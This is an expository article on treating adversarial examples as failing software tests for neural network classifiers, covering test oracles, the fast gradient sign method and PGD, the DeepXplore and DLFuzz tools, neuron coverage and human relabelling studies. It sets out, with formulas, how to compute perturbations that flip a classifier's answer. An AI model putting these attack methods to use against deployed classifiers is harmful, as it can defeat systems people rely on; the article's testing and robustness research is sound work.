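# Adversarial examples as failing tests: telling faults in neural network code from brittle models and invalid inputs

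## Tests, faults and trained classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that makes a trained classifier change its answer after someone has altered it so slightly that its correct label should stay the same. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs by the animal they show. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are large arithmetic functions whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on examples. Security researchers study adversarial examples as attacks, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) files them under "evasion", the manipulation of inputs to a model already in use. Software engineers treat these inputs as failing tests. A failing test in ordinary software is a reason to look for a defect, but with a neural network it is less clear whether there is a defect, and whether it would be in code that somebody wrote or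 in the weights that training produced.

### Tests, failures and faults

In its account of earlier research, *An Annotation-based Approach for Finding Bugs in Neural Network Programs* (Rezaalipour and Furia, 2021) divides testing a program into three steps: choosing an input, running the program on it, and checking whether the program behaved as it should. The rule used for the check is called the test oracle. The simplest oracle counts any crash as a failure. It requires no knowledge of the right answer, but it misses every wrong answer produced without a crash. A stricter oracle compares the output with the correct one, which someone must first supply. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) describes the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour as a bottleneck in automating tests.

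A failure is the wrong output or crash that the tester observes. A fault is the defect that causes it, which may be elsewhere in the code. DenseNet, a small Python library for building image-recognition networks, once contained a line that calculated a number of layers as (depth − 4) / 3. In Python 3 the division sign always returns a floating-point number, so the default depth of 40 gave 12.0 where the rest of the code needed the integer 12. The program kept running until a later call to Keras, the framework that assembles the network, where it crashed. That crash was the failure. DenseNet's developers repaired the fault, which was the division, by converting its result to an integer.

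Usage of these words varies, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes before adopting the definitions of an international software engineering standard. In *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) start the chain with a programmer's mistake, which becomes a fault when the erroneous line affects the software's behaviour. A wider definition of a fault is more useful for neural networks, since a defect can lie in training data, a configuration or the learned weights as well as in source code. "Programming error" then means a fault in the source code alone. A single fault in a network can make many test inputs fail, so counting failures is a misleading way to count faults, as *CAFD* (2026) warns.

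### The program and the trained model

To make a classifier, developers collect examples, label them correctly, and write code that defines the network and its training procedure. That code usually calls a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. During training, the program runs the network on the examples, uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The network with its final weights is the trained model, which then classifies unlabelled pictures. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, locates possible bugs in the data, in the code that developers write (the "learning program") and in the framework.

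Neural network code can be short. Rezaalipour and Furia report an average of 2,165 lines for the neural network projects in one survey of bugs. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) explain in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* that ordinary programs express their logic through control flow, the branches and loops that a programmer can read, whereas a network's behaviour depends on its weights and activation functions. Someone could therefore read all the source code without knowing what the classifier will do with a particular photograph.

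That leaves two things to test, the program and the trained model. The neural network program is ordinary software, with functions that take arguments and sometimes crash. The trained model is a function from images to labels. A poor model can come from a correct program given poor data, or from a faulty program that runs to the end without an error. Morovati and colleagues give an example of the second case from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The network's output layer produced a probability for each of several classes, but the code trained it with binary cross-entropy, a loss function for yes-or-no decisions. The developer saw only "bad performance" from the model and could not find the cause.

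Programs and models also answer to different standards of correctness. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, write the contrast down formally. An ordinary component $C$ should agree with its specification $S$ on every test $t$ in the test set $T$:

$$\forall t \in T: \; C(t) = S(t).$$

For a network $N$ the requirement is only that it agree with the specification, which may never have existed in written form, with high probability over the valid inputs $V$:

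$$\Pr(N(i) = S(i) \mid i \in V) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

A single disagreement refutes the first formula but is compatible with the second, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate that the developers are willing to accept. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, point out that even an obviously wrong classification does not justify a bug report, because nobody expects the classifier to be right every time.

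### A panda that becomes a gibbon

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that they could alter a network's prediction with changes too faint to see. They had expected networks to tolerate small changes, since these "cannot change the object category of an image".

The best-known illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, up or down, on the scale that the classifier GoogLeNet uses internally. That matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the classifier labels the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon", according to the caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*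 (2019), a review that reprints the picture. The changes look like noise, but Goodfellow and colleagues calculated for each value which direction would increase the network's loss.

A model can meet the probabilistic requirement above and still have countless inputs of this kind, because the requirement averages over naturally occurring pictures, which almost never contain such carefully computed patterns of small changes. A high score on ordinary test images is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles nearly identical ones.

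### The correspondence with failing tests

Rezaalipour and Furia write that adversarial examples "correspond to failing tests", and that locating and fixing a fault correspond to finding and changing weights in the model.

| | Ordinary program | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Arguments of a function | A slightly altered image |
| Execution | Calling the function | Running the network on the image |
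| Oracle | A known correct output, or no crash | The correct label of the unaltered image |
| Failure | Wrong output or crash | A different label |
| Locating the fault | Searching for the faulty line | Searching for the responsible weights |
| Repair | Editing the code | Changing the weights |

Most of the risk is in the oracle row. The tester reuses the original image's label for the altered image rather than labeling it afresh, assuming that images so close together belong in the same category.

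Researchers have taken the last two rows literally. DeepFault, a method that Hashemifar and colleagues summarise, adapts a technique for ranking suspicious lines of code. It compares how individual neurons behave on passing and failing inputs and ranks the neurons by suspicion. *Arachne* (2019) repairs the network by changing selected weights directly so that misclassified inputs are classified correctly. Rezaalipour and Furia mention this work mainly to distinguish it from their own tool, aNNoTest, which generates inputs for testing the program's functions.

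How far the parallel holds depends on what counts as a fault in the weights. *Bench the Weights* (2026) describes a case where it holds completely. An AI agent plants two or three bugs in a working network by moving, reordering or changing the sign of at most 3% of its weights. The altered weights look like normal trained weights, and the damage shows only when the network runs. Undoing any single bug recovers less than 20% of what the network lost, so a debugger who has found one real fault may see little improvement. Still, each bug is a deliberate change to particular weights, and reversing them all restores the original network. Someone can also adjust the weights of a brittle, newly trained classifier until a failing image passes, but there is no earlier, correct set of weights to compare them with, so "fault" has a looser meaning there than it does for DenseNet's division.

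### Three causes of one failure

Suppose a tester alters a photograph of a panda, the classifier labels it "gibbon", and the oracle reports a failure. The failure could have at least three causes, each calling for a different response: a fault in the code, a brittle model, or an invalid input.

The test itself may be wrong. Perhaps the alteration was larger than the tester thought, and the picture no longer clearly shows a panda, or shows something else. This is a spurious failure, caused by an invalid input or a wrong expected label rather than by the system under test. The tester should discard the image or correct its label, because retraining the model to answer "panda" would teach it a mistake.

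If the picture is still plainly a panda and the code does exactly what its developers intended, but the model changes its answer, the failure is due to model brittleness. The failure is genuine, because anyone who submits that picture gets a wrong answer, but inspecting the source won't reveal the cause because no line of code is wrong. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that under mild assumptions even untrained networks are brittle. For a two-way classifier of the convolutional type common in image recognition, with random weights, one step of a standard search finds an input with the opposite answer with probability at least 0.95. The distance to that input is on the order of the original's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about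 150,000 values, so the distance is roughly a quarter of one percent of the picture's length, times a constant that depends on the architecture.

A theorem about random weights may not hold for trained networks, but measurements of trained networks point the same way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 models from a public catalogue, all trained to resist adversarial examples. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8/255. So for about 18 images in every hundred, a small change turns a right answer into a wrong one. That figure is not a good reason to infer a coding mistake, because every other model in the same category does worse.

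Whether brittleness counts as a fault depends partly on the definition. *TopoMap* (2025) cites a taxonomy of deep learning faults by Nargiz Humbatova and colleagues, who use the word only for inadequacies caused by a human mistake in development or training. Under that definition, a model that competent people trained by a standard method would not be faulty, however brittle it was. Zhang and colleagues define a bug as any imperfection that causes a discrepancy between existing and required conditions, so the same brittle model has a bug if robustness is one of the requirements, even though it has no programming error.

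The remaining possibility is that the code is wrong. The developer may have chosen an unsuitable loss function, as in the Stack Overflow case, or the code that feeds pictures to the finished model may scale their pixel values differently from the code that trained it. Dwarakanath and colleagues observe that developers almost always blame a wrong output on deficient training data and collect more, which does not fix an implementation bug. They advise ruling out such bugs first. They list three causes that concern the model (deficient data, a poor architecture and a wrongly learned function) and one that concerns the code, an implementation bug. They do not list invalid test inputs, which can produce exactly the same failure report.

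These causes can also occur together. A programming error may make a model more brittle, and correcting it will usually leave some brittleness. Finding an adversarial example in a network whose code contains a known bug therefore does not prove that the bug caused it.

### Valid arguments and valid images

Spurious failures afflict tests of programs as well as tests of models, but "invalid input" means something different in each case.

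For a function, an input is valid if it meets the function's preconditions, the conditions its caller must respect. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a function that computes the square root of positive numbers and should raise an exception when it receives a negative one. DenseNet has a less obvious precondition, that the first number in the image shape must be at least 20. With anything smaller, the program eventually tries to create a layer of negative size and crashes. That crash looks much like the one from the faulty division, but it is the caller's mistake. Well-built software often separates the two situations by first checking the input, as Dola and colleagues describe, and then running either its main logic or its error handling.

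A neural network does not separate valid inputs from invalid ones in this way. Riccio and Tonella imagine a classifier of animal pictures that receives a photograph of a car. It returns the name of an animal and raises no exception, because the network accepts any array of numbers with the right dimensions and usually has no output for "this is not an animal". The function can process the photograph even though it is invalid for the task. Riccio and Tonella therefore define a valid input by human judgement, as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task's domain. The input need not be realistic. A digitally altered picture of a dog may look wildly unnatural and still be valid because a person can recognise an animal in it.

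Even when an altered input is valid in this sense, the label borrowed from the original may no longer be right. If someone alters a handwritten 3 until people read it as an 8, the result is a valid digit. A classifier that answers "8" is correct, but a test that still expects "3" will report a failure.

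## How a small change to an input becomes a failing test

A test needs an expected answer, and for a new photograph somebody has to supply one. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) begins with the ideal requirement. Let $F(x)$ be the label a person with perfect perception would give to an input $x$, and $\hat{F}(x)$ the label the network gives. The network is correct if $\hat{F}(x) = F(x)$ for every possible input. Nobody can check this, because there are too many inputs and human labels are expensive.

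Automatic testing tools add to the labelling work because they produce images much faster than people can check them. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) generated more than 1.5 million misclassified images from four standard collections. At five seconds an image, one person would need over 2,100 hours to label them, roughly a working year. Some inputs are also hard to label just by looking at them. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) give the example of a network that detects malicious software, where even a security professional has trouble judging a program file without running it.

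### Borrowing a label

Testers therefore let an altered image $x'$ borrow the label of the image $x$ that it came from. In the version that Sun and colleagues formalise, $X$ is a finite set of correctly labelled inputs, and a test $x'$ fails if some $x$ in $X$ satisfies

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{F}(x') \neq \hat{F}(x).$$

The first condition means the two inputs are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, by whichever distance $p$ stands for. This is the robustness oracle. It cannot be applied to an image that is far from every labelled one, because it relies on the label of a nearby image.

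The rule compares two answers from the same model, and neither of them is the true label of $x'$. To conclude that the model is wrong about $x'$, a tester needs two further equalities:

$$\hat{F}(x') \neq \hat{F}(x) = F(x) = F(x').$$

The tester can check that $\hat{F}(x) = F(x)$, because $x$ has a label. Vekariya and colleagues do this by starting only from images that the model classifies correctly. But the procedure does not check the assumption that the change preserves the true label, $F(x) = F(x')$.

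For very small changes, the assumption is hard to dispute. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that an 8-bit image file already discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not depend on them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they allow much larger changes, moving each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They reason that a pixel in these pictures means little more than "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits. That judgement would not carry over to photographs.

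### Measuring closeness

Sun and colleagues write that human perception would ideally decide whether two inputs are close. In practice, testers calculate a distance from the pixel values. Three distances are common, and the same changes can rank very differently depending on which one is used. For example, in a picture with 100 values, a small change to all of them can count as smaller than a large change to one value under one distance, and as larger under another.

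| Distance | What it measures | Every value moved by 0.06 | One value moved by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | Largest change to any value | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| $L_2$ (Euclidean) | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $L_0$ | Number of values changed | 100 | 1 |

A tester who sets an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1 accepts the faint overall change and rejects the bright dot. An $L_0$ limit of 10 accepts the dot and rejects the faint change, while the Euclidean distance does not distinguish the two. Sun and colleagues note that there is no consensus on which distance is best, and that the limit $\varepsilon$ depends on the problem. All three distances are also poor measures of whether a picture's content has changed. Brightening a whole photograph changes every pixel, so it can be a large change by any of them, but the objects in the photograph stay the same.

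### A correct sum with a wrong answer

A linear classifier shows how a harmless-looking change can flip an answer when the code has no error at all. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i x_i.$$

Suppose a positive score means "panda" and a negative score means "gibbon". Each of the 100 weights is either 0.1 or −0.1, and a particular picture scores 0.5, so the answer is "panda". An attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.06 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.06. Each change reduces the score by only 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006, but together they reduce it by 0.6, to −0.1, and the answer becomes "gibbon". With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1, the robustness oracle reports a failure, even though the code multiplied and added correctly both times.

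The size of the shift is $\varepsilon m n$ in Goodfellow and colleagues' notation, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. Larger pictures are therefore easier to attack. With 10,000 inputs and the same weight size and score of 0.5, changing each input by just over 0.0005 is enough.

The direction of each change matters as much as its size. If a coin toss decides whether each of the 100 inputs goes up or down by 0.06, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.06. A shift of 0.5 would be more than eight standard deviations, so a tester who adds random noise will almost never see this failure. The single large change in the table, which moves one value by 0.6, also shifts the score by only 0.06.

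Real linear classifiers behave the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against this. A network built from common components is made of many linear pieces, and if the linear explanation is right, a picture and its adversarial copy should lie on the same piece. In the networks measured, they lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The sum above therefore describes linear classifiers exactly but deep networks at best partially, although the search method that Goodfellow and colleagues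 derived from it works on both.

### Searching with the gradient

In the linear example, the weights show which way to move each input. For a deep network, the tester gets this from the gradient, a list of numbers that show how fast the model's loss rises as each input value increases. Training uses almost the same calculation. Pei and colleagues explain that the search changes the picture while keeping the weights fixed, and training does the reverse.

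The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on the picture $x$ and calculate the loss $J$ for its correct label $y$.
2. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each number, plus or minus, and multiply it by $\varepsilon$.
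4. Add the result to the picture. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, adds that values outside the permitted range, such as 0 to 255, have to be cut back to it.
5. Run the model on the new picture and compare the two answers.

In one line, before the cutting back:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. One gradient calculation is often enough. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

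Later methods search more thoroughly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the picture back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, without fixing a limit in advance. *RobOT* (2021) lists these attacks among the techniques that software testers use to generate test cases.

With PGD or the fast gradient sign method, the same $\varepsilon$ limits the search and defines the test oracle. Every image the search can produce is close enough to the original to be given the same label, so any change in the model's prediction counts as a failure without anyone checking the image. This makes the method fast, but a badly chosen $\varepsilon$ can invalidate the whole batch of tests.

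### DeepXplore and disagreement between models

Pei and colleagues wanted to make changes too large for a distance limit, such as darkening an entire road scene. They took their oracle from differential testing, in which a tester gives the same input to several programs with the same purpose and investigates any disagreement. If one driving network steers left for an image and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong.

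Their tool, DeepXplore, needs two or more trained models and a supply of unlabelled pictures. It starts from a picture $x$ that all the models place in the same class $c$, and chooses one model $F_j$ at random to turn against the others. It then changes the picture, step by step, to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \; - \; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \; + \; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that model $k$ assigns to class $c$. The first term keeps the other models confident in the original answer, and the second reduces the chosen model's confidence in it. The third term is the output of a neuron (a small computing unit in a network) that no earlier test has activated. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the three terms.

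At each step, DeepXplore calculates the gradient of this expression and adjusts the gradient to fit a constraint chosen by the user. The lighting constraint, for example, only allows all the pixels to be brightened or darkened by the same amount. DeepXplore then alters the picture and runs the models again. When they disagree, it saves the picture as a test, records which neurons it activated, and goes on to the next picture.

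DeepXplore started from 2,000 pictures for each network and found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each of three large image classifiers, and between 827 and 1,968 for each of three small digit classifiers. In one road scene, a driving network correctly turned left, but in a slightly darker version of the same scene it turned right, into the guardrail.

This oracle works even if the change alters the picture's correct label, because two different answers cannot both be right when a picture has exactly one correct label. But the picture must still have a correct label, and a badly distorted one may have none. Disagreement also does not identify the model at fault, so Pei and colleagues take a majority vote when they need a label for retraining. The oracle also misses any error that all the models share.

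The models must also differ enough for the search to find an input they classify differently. Pei and colleagues compared a digit classifier with a copy whose training set differed by one example out of 60,000, and the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the copy had one more or one fewer filter (a small pattern detector) per layer, the search found a disagreement after about 70 steps on average.

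### DLFuzz and disagreement within one model

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for a second model, which DeepXplore requires because it compares different models' answers to the same picture. DLFuzz gives one model several versions of a picture and checks whether its answer changes. It therefore uses the robustness oracle and makes the same assumption about labels.

The tool's name comes from fuzzing, a way of testing ordinary programs with large numbers of mutated inputs. Many fuzzers keep any mutated input that reaches new code and then mutate it further. DLFuzz does the same with pictures. It places the original in a queue, takes a picture from the queue, and notes the model's answer and the next four most likely classes. It also selects ten neurons to activate. It then follows the gradient of

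$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i \; - \; c \; + \; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{10} n_i,$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence in its current answer, each $c_i$ its confidence in one of the four alternatives, and each $n_i$ the output of a selected neuron. By default DLFuzz changes the picture up to three times, and runs the model after each change. If the answer changes, it saves the picture as an adversarial example. If the picture activates enough new neurons and is still close to the original, DLFuzz adds it to the queue, so a single original can yield several failing tests.

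Guo and colleagues tried both tools on six networks, with 20 starting images for each. On average, DLFuzz generated more than four times as many adversarial examples as DeepXplore, and its changes to the images were about a tenth of the size. It was slower on the largest network, ResNet50, where selecting neurons took longer.

Guo and colleagues set a Euclidean limit of 0.02 to keep the changes invisible, but their published algorithm uses this limit to choose which pictures return to the queue, not which ones count as failures. The average distances they report for digits are around 0.27 or 0.28, well above the limit. The small size of the changes is therefore partly a measured result, not something the algorithm guarantees. They also looked at all 366 adversarial examples and found none that had turned into a different object or digit.

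### Neuron coverage

DeepXplore and DLFuzz try to activate new neurons as well as change answers. The goal of activating new neurons comes from code coverage, the proportion of a program's lines that a set of tests executes. Tests cannot expose an error in a line they never run, so tests with low coverage may miss errors.

Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because every picture passes through the same few lines of arithmetic. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs executed every line of the Python code for each of their networks. They therefore counted neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the proportion of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test in the set $T$:

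$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

If a picture of a red car activates five neurons in a network of eight, neuron coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. The ten inputs that executed all the code activated at most 34% of the neurons, with an activation threshold of 0.75.

Researchers hoped that inactive neurons would point to untested behaviour, as unexecuted lines of code do. Pei and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red things. Ordinary test photographs rarely activate both, so nobody finds out that the network misclassifies a clown's face as a car. They also have some evidence that which neurons are active depends on what a picture shows. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each picture activated about 84. On average, two pictures of the same digit shared 74 active neurons,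 and two pictures of different digits shared 46.

In the clown example, one photograph of a nose and another of a red car would activate both neurons separately, giving full neuron coverage without testing the combination. Sun and colleagues criticise neuron coverage as too easy to satisfy, since a few training images can reach 100%. Their own stricter criteria are based on how a change in one neuron affects another in the next layer.

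Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold, so a coverage figure means little without it. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the coverage of unaltered test images on eight networks. Average coverage was 85.6% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

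Pei and colleagues' results contained an early sign of a problem with coverage. They ran DeepXplore on 2,000 digits with and without the coverage term, three times each. The term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and made the generated images differ more from their originals, but the number of disagreements fell each time, from 871 to 776 in the first run. They reasonably suggest that without the term, the tool may find many versions of the same underlying problem, so the smaller set found with it may be more varied. However, the experiment cannot confirm this because they did not identify the underlying problems.

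Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. They modified PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack by adding a term that spreads activity more evenly over the neurons in a layer, which raises coverage. They varied the strength of this term, the layer it acted on and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites, each with 100 images of digits, small colour photographs or driving scenes. They then calculated the correlation between coverage and the proportion of images the network got wrong, for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds.

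Of the 64 correlations, 23 were positive, 33 were negative and eight showed no relationship. Only two of the positive correlations were strong. The average success rate of the attacks was 65% without the extra term, 53% at its lowest strength and 35% at its highest. Harel-Canada and colleagues also used two automatic measures of how natural the images look. On these measures, only one of 64 results supported the claim that higher coverage goes with more natural images, and 44 showed the opposite. Raising coverage also tended to concentrate the models' wrong answers in a few classes.

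Harel-Canada and colleagues summarise this as higher coverage leading to fewer defects being found, which is slightly stronger than their figures support. Most of the correlations were weak, and a few networks showed moderate positive ones. Some loss of success is to be expected when an attack must also spread activity across neurons, because it has a second goal to satisfy. The paper also describes the result as a lack of correlation and does not call neuron coverage useless. The evidence against the original assumption, that raising coverage reliably improves a test suite, is much stronger than the evidence that coverage does harm.

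Other studies support that narrower point. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and one standard measure of robustness. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares several coverage criteria with the number of faults that test sets reveal, and concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of that number.

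Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that coverage-driven methods find fewer defects than gradient attacks. But they found that retraining a model on inputs produced by gradient attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found. The two approaches seem to find different failures, which is a reason to use both.

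### Adversarial examples as a stand-in for faults

Most of these experiments use "defect" or "fault" in a narrow sense. Harel-Canada and colleagues define the defect detection rate as the proportion of altered images that the model misclassifies. By this measure, a brittle model has many defects even if the code that produced it is correct, and a programming error counts only if it changes the model's answers on those images.

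Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to this substitution. Developers also regard mistakes in model code and badly chosen training settings as faults, but research on coverage has concentrated on adversarial examples and evaluated little else. Kim and colleagues attribute this largely to adversarial examples having become known earlier and being widely recognised as a threat. They also reject the expectation that a set of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than ordinary test images. In conventional software, a single test that exposes a bug usually runs less of the code than a large suite in which every test passes.

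Kim and colleagues support the argument with a small experiment on mutants, copies of a model with deliberately inserted faults. DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common developer mistakes, produced 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier. A test set "kills" a mutant when it reveals the inserted fault. The ordinary test images killed 44 mutants. After the researchers altered those images with an adversarial method, keeping the changes too weak to affect the original model's answers, the images killed 46.

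All of those altered images would pass the robustness oracle on the original model, yet they revealed about as many inserted faults as the ordinary images did. A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images were better, and Kim and colleagues present the result only as a counterexample. The result does show that the number of adversarial examples in a test set is a poor proxy for its ability to detect developers' mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend evaluating coverage criteria on real faults, or on inserted faults until a good collection of real ones exists.

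### Coverage-guided fuzzing in 2026

Researchers still use neuron coverage despite the criticism. The standard procedure in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps a mutated input if it activates a new neuron or violates the property under test. Vekariya and colleagues compared the 84 combinations of seven coverage criteria, three rules for choosing which image to mutate next, and four image collections.

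The seven criteria led to similar final coverage and similar gains from retraining, but their running times differed widely. The fastest criterion measures how far the network's internal representation of a picture lies from the average for its class, and took about two hours per collection. Neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, and a finer version that divides each neuron's range into 1,500 sections took more than two days. Because every combination used some form of coverage, the study does not show how much better any criterion is than mutating pictures with no guidance.

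The rule for choosing which image to mutate mattered more. The rule from TensorFuzz, an early fuzzer, repeatedly chose recent mutations, and the failures came from only 7% of the available starting images. A new rule that limits how often the fuzzer can mutate any one starting image raised this to 78%. Models retrained on the TensorFuzz failures lost an average of 21 percentage points of accuracy on the original test images. Retraining on failures found with the new rule largely avoided this loss.

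Retraining raised average accuracy across the seven criteria from 2.8% to 80.4% on failing images kept out of the training data. Vekariya and colleagues used new training images and did not correct any source code, which suggests that most of the failures came from what the models had learned.

They also dropped the distance limit. Their fuzzer adds fog, rain, blur and changes of brightness, which a car's camera might well encounter but which alter too many pixels to satisfy a strict $L_p$ bound. The expected label still comes from the original image. They justify this by the judgement that a traffic sign in fog is the same sign and that a person could still read it, rather than by a small distance.

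## When a nearby input deserves a different label

The robustness oracle assumes that a small change to an input preserves its true label $F(x)$. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing people altered pictures and asking what they see. How often the label stays the same depends on the limit $\varepsilon$, what the search was designed to find, and how robust the attacked model was.

### What an altered picture can turn into

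An altered handwritten 3 may still be a 3, or it may have become an 8, a shape that could be either, or a smudge. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, account for the smudge by adding a "garbage class", written $\bot$, to the labels that $F$ can return. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) similarly defines an altered input as an adversarial example only if it has the same true class as the original and that class is not "nonrelevant". Under this definition, a 3 that has become an 8 or a smudge is not an adversarial example, whatever the model answers.

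The shape that could have either label fits neither scheme, because $F$ returns a single answer for each picture. In human studies, researchers usually set an agreement threshold, such as 70% of the people asked, and treat pictures below it as having no clear label. The number of ambiguous pictures therefore depends partly on that threshold.

The oracle only registers whether the model's answer changed, so its verdict is reliable only when the original class survives.

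| The altered picture shows | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The original class | Pass, correctly | Failure, correctly |
| Another class | Pass, although the model is wrong | Failure, even if the new answer is right |
| Something ambiguous | Pass, although another answer may be as good | Failure, although the new answer may be as good |
| Nothing in the domain | Pass, although no answer is right | Failure, although no answer is right |

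### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that would alter the label a person would give it, without consulting any model. Most attacks instead try to change the model's label and assume the human label stays the same. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program took training digits of other classes, rotated, shifted and stretched them slightly, and chose a close match as a target. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, it moved the original's pixels as far towards the target as the limit allowed. In the $L_0$ attack, which changes few pixels, it copied only the groups of pixels needed to turn, say, an 8 into a 3. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

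Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. A digit's label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

| Alteration | Digits with a new human label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels (about 26 of 784 on average, when it worked) | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% |
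| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The unaltered digits were easy, since all the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100. Researchers also use these limits, and 0.3 is not far above the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues judged harmless.

That judgement may well have been right for their pictures. Nothing in a search for images that mislead a model steers it toward drawing a different digit, so 21% is not an estimate of how many failures in an ordinary test at 0.3 are spurious. The 21% does show that legible pictures of other digits lie within the limit, and the 88% for hand-altered digits shows that the automatic search missed many of them.

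### How the oracle passes a wrong answer

Tramèr and colleagues next tested several models on the relabelled digits. On digits altered by up to 0.3, an ordinary network's answers matched the new human labels 33% of the time. The answers of a network given adversarial training (training on altered pictures with their original labels) never matched them. Under a PGD attack with the same limit, the adversarially trained network scores 92% by the original labels. It had learned to give the same answer for any change within the limit, including changes that turn the digit into a different one.

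A mathematical proof of robustness does not help here. Another research group had published a digit classifier that was guaranteed to keep the correct answer on 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits, this classifier matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it matched the human labels 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and for many of these pictures the original answer is wrong.

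Several of the same researchers had earlier described an extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). This classifier is useless, but it never fails a robustness test because no alteration can change its answer.

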